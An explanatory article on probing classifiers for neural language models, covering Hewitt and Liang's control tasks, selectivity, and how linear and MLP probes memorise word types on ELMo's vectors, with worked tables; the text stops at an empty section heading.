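# Control tasks and the faithfulness of probing classifiers

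## What is a probe, and what does a high score leave open?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from the internal vectors of a neural network. The property may be a word's part of speech, the tense of a sentence's main verb or the number of lines in a piece of code. Training changes only the probe, not the network. When the probe then predicts the property well on new text, researchers have often concluded that the network learned something about the property. That conclusion is disputed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test of how well a probe can score by memorising. A year later, Tiago Pimentel and co-authors replied that researchers should always use the best-scoring probe.

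According to Belinkov's 2022 survey, *Probing Classifiers*, the method may have first been used in two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a classifier to each layer of an image recognition network, called these classifiers probes, and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. The same arrangement is now used on large language models, and *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting vulnerabilities in code, describes a linear classifier after each layer as the typical set-up for them.

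### Representations, ELMo and BERT

A neural network for language turns each word of its input into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, and computes a new vector for that word at every layer. The word's representation at a given layer is its vector there. Older methods gave each word type (the word as a vocabulary item) a single vector, while newer networks give each word token (one occurrence of the word in a sentence) its own. "Play" in a baseball report and "play" in a Broadway notice are two tokens of one type, and their vectors differ because the surrounding words differ.

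That example comes from *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ELMo, the network that Hewitt and Liang probed in 2019. ELMo consists of two language models, one that predicts each word from the words before it and one that predicts it from the words after it. Each has two layers of LSTM, a type of network that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a memory of what it has processed. Together, the two models produce 1,024 numbers per token at each layer. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) instead used a Transformer, in which every position can draw on every other position at once. They trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the word pieces in each text from the context on both sides. BERT has two versions, one with 12 layers of 768 numbers per token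 and one with 24 layers of 1,024.

Neither network received grammatical labels in this training, so linguists and engineers wanted to examine the networks' vectors. If the vectors contained grammatical information anyway, the networks had learned it by predicting words.

### Two tasks

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word its grammatical class. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, give the example "Soon she was running the office" from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper English with grammatical annotation. The correct tags are adverb, pronoun, past-tense verb, verb in -ing, determiner and noun. The Treebank has 45 tags. Many words nearly always take the same one, so a table of words and their usual tags is enough to label most of a text correctly without looking at the sentences.

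Dependency edge prediction is the task of finding each word's head, the word on which it depends grammatically. In "Soon she was running the office", the head of "the" is "office" and the head of "office" is "running". The output is the head's position, so the correct output for "the" is 6, because "office" is the sixth word. "Running" is the root of the sentence and has no head in it, so Hewitt and Liang leave such words out of the scoring. A table of words helps less here because the same word can have different heads in different sentences. In "The office closed early", the head of "office" is "closed", at position 3, instead of "running", at position 4.

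### How a probe learns and how researchers score it

The researcher runs annotated sentences through the frozen network, stores each token's vector and pairs it with the correct label. The researcher then trains the probe on most of these pairs and tests it on the rest.

A linear probe computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where *h* is the representation, *A* a matrix of learned weights and *b* a list of constants. For each of the 45 tags, the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, and the softmax turns these sums into probabilities. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or two hidden layers between the representation and the output. With one hidden layer, and leaving out the constants, it computes softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*)), where *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying *g* lets the probe learn patterns that no weighted sum can express. For example, if a network marked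 nouns by making exactly one of two coordinates large, and left both small or both large for every other word, an MLP probe could separate the nouns but a linear probe could not. An MLP probe also has many more adjustable numbers. On ELMo's vectors, one with 1,000 hidden units has over a million, compared with about 46,000 for a linear tagging probe.

To predict dependency edges, the probe has to compare words, so it pairs the word's vector with that of each candidate head and scores each pair. The counterpart of the linear probe is a bilinear probe, which computes the score as the product of one vector, a single matrix and the other vector.

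Accuracy is the percentage of test tokens for which the probe's most probable label is the correct one. Cross-entropy also takes account of how much probability the probe gave to that label:

cross-entropy = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *p*(correct label of token *i*), summed over the *N* test tokens.

Cross-entropy is measured in bits, and lower is better. A probe that always gives the correct tag a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, and one that spreads its probability evenly over 45 tags has about 5.5 bits. Two probes with perfect accuracy can have very different cross-entropies. If the correct tag always gets a probability of 0.51, the cross-entropy is 0.97 bits; at 0.99, it is below 0.02 bits. Probes are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, but most papers report accuracy.

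### Why a high score is ambiguous

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer tagged 97.3% of test words correctly, and one on the second layer tagged 96.8%. Other researchers' purpose-built taggers reached 97.3% to 97.8%. Peters and colleagues called such probes a direct test of the representations, reasoning that a linear classifier adds only a little capacity of its own.

A probe's score depends on both the vectors and the labelled examples, and the experiment does not separate their contributions. In the extreme case, a representation keeps all the information in the input sentence. Any label that depends on the sentence then also depends on the representation, and a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn the connection, whether or not the network did anything to extract the label. Hewitt's blog post on the 2019 paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, uses the analogy of a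 camera. We can train a classifier to recognise objects in photographs, but we don't conclude from this that the camera learned to recognise them.

The argument concerns a limit, but real probes have finite size and finite data, so how close they come to it has to be measured. To do this, Zhang and Bowman first gave each word type a vector of random numbers and trained a probe to tag words from these vectors alone. The probe reached 90.2% accuracy, against 89.9% for a table of each word's most frequent tag. The vectors only identified the words, so the probe must have learned each word's usual tag from the training labels.

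### Untrained networks

The main experiment compared LSTM networks that differed only in their training. Zhang and Bowman trained some as language models, some to translate English into German, some to reproduce their input and some to predict the neighbouring sentence, on up to 63 million sentences of similar text. They left one network untrained, with weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1. A random encoder like this still mixes each word with its neighbours, but no data has shaped how it does so. They trained the probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, on all of the Treebank's training sentences, on a tenth of them, or on a hundredth (roughly 400). The tagging accuracies below, in per cent, are for the largest bidirectional language model at its best layer and for the first layer of the untrained network.

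| Labelled data for the probe | Trained language model | Untrained network | Each word's most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.9 | 93.7 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 96.1 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |

With all the data, the probe on the untrained network scored 93.7%, 3.2 points below the probe on the trained one. The untrained network had learned nothing, yet its probe achieved more than half of the trained network's advantage over the table of frequent tags. The gap is not trivial, since the untrained network's probe made twice as many errors. But a researcher who saw only the 93.7% might well have concluded that the untrained network had learned grammar.

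The gap between the trained and untrained models widened when the probe had less training data. With 1% of the data, the trained model's score fell by about two points and the untrained model's by nineteen, which put the untrained model below the table of frequent tags. The gap also widened on a harder task, with 1,327 tags that record how each word combines with its neighbours, and both scores fell further. The trained model went from 93.1% with full data to 83.9% with 1%, and the untrained model from 85.4% to 60.9%.

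Zhang and Bowman suggested that, given enough examples, a probe can recover the neighbouring words from an untrained network's vector and memorise which combinations of words go with which tag. To check this, they trained further probes to identify the word a few positions away, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. These probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. The result fits the explanation well, but the evidence is indirect, because it shows that the vectors contained the information needed for memorising but not how much of it the tagging probe used. The result also counts in favour of the trained networks, because their better tagging scores cannot come from keeping a better record of the neighbouring words.

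Alain and Bengio found a similar effect with images. The layers of an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random encoders have since become a common baseline, and a score above the baseline is evidence that training added something. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks, which give each word type a random label, to measure what the probe can do by itself, which the baseline does not measure.

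### Simple probes or complex ones

Alain and Bengio kept their probes linear because, in their view, a probe should measure how far the network has brought the correct answer into a form that a simple classifier can use. The network's own final layer is such a classifier, since it is also linear. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so by the data processing inequality it cannot contain more information about the answer than that earlier layer did. Yet in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the error of their linear probes fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. The information had become easier to use. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed out as rows of digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the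 lion only in the photograph.

There was also a practical reason to use linear probes. Training one is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a false optimum, but adding a hidden layer removes this guarantee. Alain and Bengio thought multi-layer probes "premature". They also warned that even a linear probe might fit anything, including random labels, if it had too many input features, and its measurements would then be meaningless.

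The argument for complex probes is that a network may store a property in a form that no weighted sum can pick up. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) designed ten tasks on sentence vectors with 100,000 training sentences each, so that researchers could train large multi-layer probes in case the properties were "non-linearly encoded". This concern is reasonable because most layers of a network are non-linear, so the next layer may use something that a linear probe misses. Conneau and colleagues also guarded against memorising. In their task on verb tense, no target verb form occurs in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe gains nothing from a list of those forms.

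For some years, the choice between simple and complex probes seemed to matter little. Belinkov notes that in several studies, complex probes scored higher but ranked representations in much the same order. But this agreement offers little reassurance if both kinds of probe can memorise.

### Three questions under one word

A probe's score can be faithful to the representation in several senses. Belinkov found that researchers had taken a good score as a sign of the representation's quality, of information being readable or extractable, and sometimes of how the network does its own task, often without defining these terms. Researchers need to answer separately whether the information is present, whether it is easy to extract, and whether the model uses it.

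Information is present if somebody with unlimited computing power and unlimited examples could predict the property from the vector. This is a weak condition, because a lossless encoding contains every property of its input, even if the network is untrained. The random encoder's score of 93.7% shows how much information about parts of speech survives in an arbitrary mixture of words. A low score does not show that the information is absent, because a stronger probe might find it.

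How easily a property can be extracted depends on the probe and the amount of training data. Zhang and Bowman's two networks score about the same when a large probe is trained on the full Treebank, but 20 points apart when the same probe is trained on a hundredth of it. Alain and Bengio's preference for linear probes is likewise a choice of which probe to use to measure ease of extraction.

A high probe score doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. The researcher trains the probe separately, after the network has been trained, and the score doesn't take the network's own predictions into account. A word's part-of-speech tag could be easy to read from ELMo's vectors only because the word itself is, while ELMo's predictions depend on something else. To test whether the network uses the tag, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the output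 changes.

According to *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a probing experiment can test whether a representation has features that predict a property, that are accessible to a particular family of probes trained in a particular way on particular data, and that generalize to held-out examples better than a baseline's features do. It does not test what the network does with those features.

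## How does a control task work?

In a control task, the probe receives the same vectors as in the original task, but Hewitt and Liang replace the grammatical labels with a random label for each word type. No network can have learned these labels from its own training, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them from the labelled examples. Tests with a random encoder instead keep the real labels and replace the trained network.

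### Building the task

For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure has five steps:

1. List every word type in the corpus, including types that occur only in the test text.
2. For each type *v*, draw one of the 45 tags at random. Hewitt and Liang call the result the type's control behaviour and write it *C*(*v*).
3. Replace each token's real tag with the tag of its type, whatever the surrounding words. Use the same tags for the training text and the test text.
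4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same frozen vectors with these labels, and measure its accuracy on the test text.
5. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real task.

The result is the selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A control task gives a word the same label in every sentence, whereas a word's real part-of-speech tag can change with context. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, list six tags for "back", including adjective ("a back seat"), verb ("back the bill") and adverb. A real tagger has to use the surrounding sentence to choose among them. In the control task, "back" has a single tag, perhaps "determiner", in all six uses.

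Hewitt and Liang draw the tags in proportion to their real frequency. A tag that covers 14% of the tokens in the corpus has a 14% chance of being drawn each time. They say the exact distribution isn't crucial, but this choice makes the tags about equally common in both tasks, so guessing is about equally accurate in both. If all 45 tags were equally likely, a probe that always guessed the same tag would be right about 2% of the time instead of 14%. The match is only approximate, because a very frequent word like "the" adds all its tokens to whichever tag is drawn for it.

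The procedure has changed little since 2019. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) applied it to a corpus of African-language texts with part-of-speech tags, using the same random table to relabel the training, validation and test texts. Belinkov defines selectivity using a general performance measure instead of accuracy, so researchers can subtract other scores in the same way.

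### The version for dependency edges

In dependency edge prediction, where the output is the head's position, a random position for each word type would not work, because a type with the label 9 would have no valid output in a sentence of six words. Hewitt and Liang therefore draw a rule for each type, choosing with equal probability among three:

- attach to self: the output is the word's own position;
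- attach to first: the output is 1;
- attach to last: the output is the position of the last word.

For "Soon she was running the office", leaving out the root "running", one possible draw looks like this:

| Position | Word | Real head | Rule drawn for the type | Control output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soon | 4 | last | 6 |
| 2 | she | 4 | first | 1 |
| 3 | was | 4 | self | 3 |
| 5 | the | 6 | first | 1 |
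| 6 | office | 4 | self | 6 |

In "The office closed early", "office" still attaches to itself, so its output is 2, its position in that sentence. The output changes from sentence to sentence even though the rule stays the same. These attachments don't form a grammatical tree, but that isn't a problem because Hewitt and Liang score each word's head separately in the real task too.

This version requires slightly more of the probe than the tagging version. To follow the rule "attach to last", the probe has to recognise the word and determine which candidate head comes last in the sentence. A low control score could therefore mean that the vectors contain little information about position, even if the probe is good at memorising words.

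### Why the labels need structure and randomness

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt explains the purpose of the design with an invented language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. Suppose a network marks Q words as M, and both R and S words as N. A probe that receives only these marks cannot separate R from S, and its errors show that the network doesn't separate them either.

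Real vectors usually also contain information about which word they belong to. The probe can then learn from the labelled examples that the word *a* is an R and the word *b* is an S. The errors disappear, although the network still doesn't distinguish between the two classes. Hewitt calls this the probe confounder problem. A control task measures how much a probe can memorise about words in this way when it can't use grammar.

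A control task works only if the label of each word type is drawn independently, a property Hewitt and Liang call randomness. If the labels followed a natural pattern, such as the word's first letter or its topic, the network might already represent that pattern and the probe could extract it. With independent draws, the label of "office" gives no information about the label of "offices" or "bureau", so the probe has to learn each type separately.

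The labels also need structure, meaning that all tokens of a type share one label. A probe that has learned the label of "office" in training can then use it whenever the word appears in new text. Without this structure, nothing the probe learned would apply to new text, and every probe would score at chance.

To learn a control task, a probe has to learn the labels itself, but it relies on the network's vectors to tell which word each one represents. Hewitt and Liang's statement that only the probe itself can learn a control task is therefore true only of the labels. If a layer's vectors barely distinguished between words, even a very flexible probe would do badly on the control task. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation, so the same probe can have different selectivities on two layers of one network.

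### The highest possible score

Even a perfect memoriser cannot reach 100% accuracy on a control task, because the test text contains words that are not in the training text. Hewitt and Liang give the maximum accuracy as the share of test tokens whose word types occur in the training text, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

Invented numbers make the calculation concrete. Take a test text of 1,000 tokens, of which 950 belong to types that also occur in the training text. A plain lookup table, which lists each training type with its label, gets all 950 right. For the other 50, the table has no entry. Their labels come from independent draws, so nothing in the training data helps to predict them, and the best strategy is to guess the commonest label every time. If that label covers 14% of tokens, the guess is right for about 7 of the 50. The total is 957, or

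0.95 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.957.

No probe can do better except by luck. In the dependency version, a guess among the three rules is right about a third of the time, so the ceiling on the same text would be about 96.7%.

The ceiling depends heavily on how often words recur. It would fall to 82.8% if only 80% of the test tokens had word types seen in training, and to 14% if none did. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes language models for the number of characters in a word, using training and test data that share no word types. A table of memorised words would therefore score at chance, and the paper concludes that control tasks do not apply to it. The formula supports this, since every probe would get the same score on a control task. Conneau and colleagues used the same kind of split for their verb tense task. Probes gain nothing from memorising words under such a split, but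 it is hardly possible for ordinary tagging, because nearly every English sentence contains words like "the" and "of".

### Why a lookup table also does well on real tags

Control tasks matter because memorising words can help with the real task. In part-of-speech tagging, giving each word its most frequent tag is about 92% accurate on *Wall Street Journal* text, according to Jurafsky and Martin. In that corpus, 86% of word types have only one tag. The ambiguous types are common words and make up 55% of the tokens, but most of them strongly favour one tag. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also say that words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, although they reject the idea that a probe should lose credit for learning the task.

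The table scores 92% on real tags, against a ceiling of 95.7% on the control task, so its selectivity is about −3.7. It does better on the control task because every word there has exactly one label, while on the real task it always gets the rarer uses of "back" wrong.

Most probes show the opposite pattern because they start with vectors, not a table. The vectors of nouns may have features in common, and if they do, the probe can learn one rule and apply it to thousands of nouns. It can't do this with random labels. "Office" and "lobster" may have similar vectors but different control tags, so the probe has to find features that distinguish the two words and attach a separate label to each.

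Memorising words can be easier for a probe than predicting a property that depends mostly on context. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) follows probes through the training of two language models. Two of its tasks are to predict the length of a word's dependency arc and the word's depth in the sentence's tree. On both, selectivity was negative at every stage of training, because a linear probe could easily recover the word's identity, while the true answer depended more on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily, which suggests that the models were acquiring relevant information. A negative value therefore doesn't show that the information is missing, and the paper recommends caution in interpreting negative selectivity.

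### Two senses of memorisation

In machine learning, "memorising" usually means overfitting to single examples. A flexible classifier learns the answer to each training example, including its accidents and errors, and then does worse on new ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated an extreme case in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and assigned each photograph a class at random. Several kinds of network still learned the training labels with 99.3% to 100% accuracy. On test photographs, they scored between 9.8% and 10.6%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs and 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.2% of the random training labels.

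Overfitting of this kind is easy to detect because it lowers the score on held-out data, whereas type memorisation raises that score. When "office" appears in a test sentence, the token and its vector are new, but the label that the probe learned for the word still applies. Testing on unseen sentences therefore does not guard against type memorisation. A probe that had memorised every training type perfectly would score 100% on the control task's training text and 95.7% on its test text, so comparing these two scores alone would show little sign of overfitting.

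Researchers often constrain probes to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that this does not reliably make probes selective. That result makes sense, because a probe that memorises a label for each word type has hardly any gap to narrow.

The difference between the two kinds of random label is easy to overlook in current work. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports probes on 13 language models that reached accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91 on a task with three classes. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the examples, the average fell to 0.332, about what guessing would give. They take the drop as evidence that the probes depend on meaningful labels. The drop shows that the real labels follow a pattern that a probe can learn, but not whether the pattern came from the language model's own processing or from recurring words in the input, because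 any probe, however large, should score about a third on labels shuffled this way. To find out, the researchers would have to give the same random label to every example that shares some recurring feature, as Hewitt and Liang did with word types.

### Equal accuracy, different selectivity

Suppose two researchers probe the same layer of the same network, one with a small probe and the other with a large one. Both test on the invented text from above, which has 1,000 tokens and a control ceiling of 957.

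| Probe | Correct on real tags | Correct on control tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 970 | 700 | 27.0 |
| Large | 970 | 930 | 4.0 |

Both probes score 97% on the real task. On the control task, the large probe gets only 27 fewer tokens right than a perfect table of the random labels would, so it has learned nearly the whole table. It could have learned a table of real tags just as well, so memorisation may explain much of its 97%. The small probe had the same opportunity to memorise but fell 257 tokens short of a perfect table. Its 97% is harder to explain by memorisation alone, so it is better evidence that the vectors encode parts of speech in a usable form.

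Hewitt and Liang compare a linear probe and an MLP-1 probe with accuracies of 97.2% and 97.3% and selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5. They think the MLP's greater flexibility may explain its slightly higher accuracy, and that researchers should be cautious about treating that accuracy as a property of the representation. The *Wall Street Journal* corpus contains about 51,500 word types, so the linear probe has less than one parameter per type and the MLP has about twenty. These ratios do not strictly limit how well a probe can do by memorising, because a probe that memorised only the frequent types would cover most of the text.

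Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP probes and compared their errors by hand. The MLPs were clearly better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the Penn Treebank tags "rental" as an adjective. The linear probes were better with names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where the Treebank tags "Systems" as a singular proper noun but the MLPs often labeled it plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs combined two separate signals, one for proper nouns and one for plural endings, into a distinction that the network itself may not make. If so, this would be an example of the probe confounder problem, but they did not test the hypothesis. The MLPs' success with adjectives, however, may come from information that the linear probes missed.

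A probe can have low selectivity even if its accuracy on the real task comes entirely from the representation. The control score measures how much a probe can memorise when it has no other way to predict the labels. On real tags, using a feature that all nouns share may be easier than learning the nouns one by one. A large probe that used only this shared feature on the real task could still score 93% on the control task, so the 4-point selectivity of the large probe in the table doesn't show that only 4 of its 97 points come from the network.

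Hewitt and Liang say that selectivity puts a probe's accuracy in the context of its capacity to memorise. Aduah and Meyer make the stronger claim that it isolates the contribution of the model's linguistic knowledge. In their experiments on seven language models, selectivity was positive at every layer for five of six African languages, and Igbo was the exception. They attribute Igbo's result to the small amount of text from its language family in the models' training data. That is plausible, and earlier taggers had also done worse on Igbo than on the other languages. But selectivity would also be low if the probes could memorise Igbo's words unusually easily, and we can't tell from selectivity alone which explanation is right.

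## How over-parameterised were the usual probes?

In 2019, MLP probes were at least as popular as linear ones, and their hidden layers commonly had a few hundred or 1,000 units. Hewitt and Liang tested how much such probes could memorise by training them on ELMo's vectors, once with real labels and once with control labels. Their version of ELMo was trained on 5.5 billion words of Wikipedia and news text. Most of their experiments used its first layer, because other researchers had recently found that this layer's vectors transferred best to a wide variety of tasks.

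The labelled data came from the Penn Treebank, with the traditional 39,832 training sentences. Hewitt and Liang measured accuracy on the development set, which is reserved for choosing settings. They also used it to decide when to lower the learning rate and stop training, so the scores may be slightly optimistic. That hardly matters for a 20-point difference in selectivity, but it is a reason to give little weight to a difference of a tenth of a point in accuracy.

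### The default probes

By default, the MLP probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The only constraint on the probes was a limit of 100,000 training steps, or about 40 passes through the data. The table gives their scores in per cent. Some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the gap between the two accuracies, presumably because of rounding.

| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
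|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tagging | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Edges | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Edges | MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

MLP-1 was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the control task. The hidden layer therefore barely improved real tagging but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. A second hidden layer changed little on either task. The linear probe could also memorise. It gave the correct random tag to 71.2% of the words, whereas always guessing the most common tag would be right only about 14% of the time.

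The choice of probe is harder for dependency edges. MLP-2 was 4.9 percentage points more accurate than the bilinear probe at identifying real heads, so a researcher who avoids MLPs may miss some information in the vectors. But both MLPs also scored over 90% on the control task, which uses random rules, and MLP-1 scored higher on that task than on the real one.

The control task for edges is also easier to memorise. For each word type, the probe has to learn one of three equally likely rules, which takes 1.6 bits, compared with up to 5.5 bits for one of 45 tags. Selectivities are therefore comparable only within a task, and the bilinear probe's 6.6 on edges and the 26.0 on tagging don't show which of the two probes memorises more.

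In discussing the default settings, Hewitt and Liang give the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7 and MLP-2 a selectivity of 1.3, but their table lists those numbers for probes trained with dropout. The default values in the table are 6.6 and 1.9. The table is very likely right, since the bilinear probe's accuracies of 89.0 on the linguistic task and 82.4 on the control task differ by 6.6, and a separate comparison of layers gives the same default probe a selectivity of 6.7. The bilinear probe is still the most selective of the three on edges, but by about 5 to 7 points instead of 15 or more.

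### Six ways to limit a probe

Hewitt and Liang next looked for settings that would make a probe more selective without losing much accuracy. They say they tried six methods but describe five: limiting rank or hidden size, dropout, less training data, weight decay and early stopping. The total is six if limiting a linear probe's rank and limiting an MLP's hidden size are counted separately.

They then picked one setting by hand for each probe. The table compares these choices with the defaults and with moderate dropout. Each cell gives accuracy on the real task, then selectivity.

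| Probe | Default | Dropout of 0.4 | Chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, tagging | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 33.0 |
| MLP-1, tagging | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 16.6 |
| MLP-2, tagging | 97.3 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 15.4 |
| Bilinear, edges | 89.0 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 7.9 |
| MLP-1, edges | 92.3 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 6.2 |
| MLP-2, edges | 93.9 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 3.0 |

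A linear probe whose matrix has rank 10 reduces the vector's 1,024 numbers to 10 weighted sums, then computes the scores of all 45 tags from those 10. An MLP with 10 hidden units has a similar bottleneck. Hewitt and Liang tried ranks and hidden sizes of 2, 4, 10 and 45 for tagging, and 5, 10, 50 and 100 for edges. On tagging, cutting the hidden layer of MLP-1 from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. On edges, the probes needed about 50 units to stay accurate.

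Dropout sets a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step, so that the probe cannot depend on any one of them. It was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it made the tagging MLPs slightly less selective. It raised MLP-2's real accuracy by 0.1 points and its control accuracy by 0.9. A likely reason is that dropout helps a classifier generalise to new examples. On a control task, the new examples are further tokens of words the probe has already seen, so a probe that generalises better also recalls its memorised labels better.

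Dropout made the linear and bilinear probes more selective. The bilinear probe's selectivity rose by 10 points, and its accuracy also improved. Its selectivity was 16.7 with dropout and 7.9 with the setting Hewitt and Liang picked by hand, which contradicts their statement that the hand-picked settings gave considerably higher selectivity than dropout in all cases.

Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on 4,000 and on 400 sentences, following Zhang and Bowman, who had used smaller training sets to distinguish trained from untrained networks. They expected a probe to need fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise individual words. The smaller training sets did increase selectivity on part-of-speech tagging without much loss of accuracy, but on dependency edge prediction, accuracy fell too far for the method to be useful.

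Part of the increase in selectivity on tagging comes from how the control task works. With 400 training sentences, many more of the test words are new to the probe, which lowers the highest possible control score even if the probe can memorise just as much. The higher selectivity still indicates that the probe's accuracy on the real task does not depend on memorising words, but it does not mean that the probe has become worse at memorising, whereas an increase from shrinking the hidden layer does.

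**Weight decay** penalises large weights during training. It worked best on edges, where a decay constant of 0.1 raised the selectivity of MLP-1 from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%. The constant is hard to choose. Hewitt and Liang tried 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and a researcher could not have known in advance which would work.

Hewitt and Liang tested early stopping by ending training after a fixed number of steps, from 50,000 down to 1,500. Even 1,500 steps, which cover only about 60% of the training data, had little effect on selectivity in tagging. Common words occur so often that a probe can probably learn their labels in less than one pass. Early stopping did make the MLPs more selective in edge prediction, although Hewitt and Liang count it among the methods that failed.

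No method worked over a broad range of settings, so finding a selective MLP takes a search. Linear and bilinear probes were fairly selective without one, which Hewitt and Liang consider a practical advantage. They also note that the most accurate probes on edges are still MLPs after the search, and conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. The evidence for this is weaker after the search. Among the hand-picked probes, MLP-2 is 1.8 points more accurate than the bilinear probe, down from 4.9 with default settings, and MLP-1 is half a point less accurate.

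### What "over-parameterised" means here

In machine learning, a model is often called over-parameterised if it has more parameters than training examples. The linear tagging probe is not over-parameterised in this sense, because it has little more than one parameter per training sentence, and every sentence contains many tagged words. Hewitt and Liang instead call a probe over-parameterised if a researcher can constrain it heavily and lose hardly any accuracy. By this standard, all the usual probes were over-parameterised, including the linear one, which lost only 0.2 points when its rank was reduced to 10.

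A tagging probe takes 1,024 numbers as input and outputs 45 scores. Its parameters are one weight for every number that feeds into each hidden unit or score, plus one constant per unit or score.

| Tagging probe | Calculation | Parameters | Control accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45 × 1,024 + 45 | 46,125 | 71.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 10 × 1,024 + 45 × 10 + 45 | 10,735 | 64.0 |
| MLP-1, 1,000 units | 1,000 × 1,024 + 45 × 1,000 + 1,045 | 1,070,045 | 92.8 |
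| MLP-1, 10 units | 10 × 1,024 + 45 × 10 + 55 | 10,745 | 80.6 |

The usual MLP has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smaller one but tags real text only slightly better, so it was far larger than it needed to be for similar accuracy.

But the 10-unit MLP is also less than a quarter the size of the full linear probe, and it still memorises more, scoring 80.6% on the control task against 71.2%. The rank-10 linear probe is an even closer match for the MLP. Both reduce the vector to 10 numbers and compute 45 scores from them, and their sizes differ by 10 constants out of more than 10,000. The main difference is that the MLP applies a function *g*, which replaces negative numbers with zero, before computing the scores. The MLP's control accuracy is 16.6 points higher, while its real accuracy is only 0.2 points higher. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of how much a probe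 can memorise, at least when we compare probes of different kinds.

A linear probe probably memorises control tags less well than an MLP because it can assign each tag to only one region of the vector space. It chooses the tag with the highest weighted sum. If "determiner" has the highest sum for two different vectors, it also has the highest sum for every vector on the straight line between them, so the region for each tag has no gaps or dents. This is a minor limitation if words of one class have similar vectors, as nouns may. But words that share a random control tag are scattered among all the others, and a single region can hardly include them all without also including words with different tags. An MLP can assign the same tag to several separate regions, so even 10 hidden units help it to memorise.

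Hewitt and Liang give the size of the small MLP as 45 hidden units in one passage of their paper, but as 10 in the caption of their results table. Hewitt's blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, also gives 10. The conclusion does not depend on which size is correct. With 45 units, the MLP would have 48,195 parameters, about as many as the full linear probe, but its selectivity of 16.6 would still be well below the linear probe's 26.0.

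A probe with a simple formula can still be large. The bilinear probe for edges multiplies two vectors of 1,024 numbers by a matrix between them, which has over a million entries. Its size may help explain why the probe scored 82.4% on the control task.

### What the errors suggest

The linear and MLP probes had nearly the same tagging accuracy but made different mistakes. The MLPs were slightly better at many categories, but by far the largest part of their advantage came from telling adjectives and nouns apart.

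The linear probes closed most of this gap on company names ending in -s, such as "Dataproducts". The MLPs often tagged these as plural proper nouns (NNPS) instead of singular ones (NNP). Hewitt and Liang saw this as a possible case of a probe making a distinction that is not in ELMo's representations.

The linear probes may have tagged "Dataproducts" correctly because they could not detect plural names, not because they were more faithful to ELMo. Singular proper nouns are far more common in the Treebank than plural ones, so a probe that could not tell them apart would usually choose the singular tag, which is correct for "Dataproducts". One could test this by counting how often the linear probes mislabel real plurals such as "Americans". If they mislabel most of these, the failure to detect plurals is the better explanation.

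### Which layer of ELMo is better at parts of speech?

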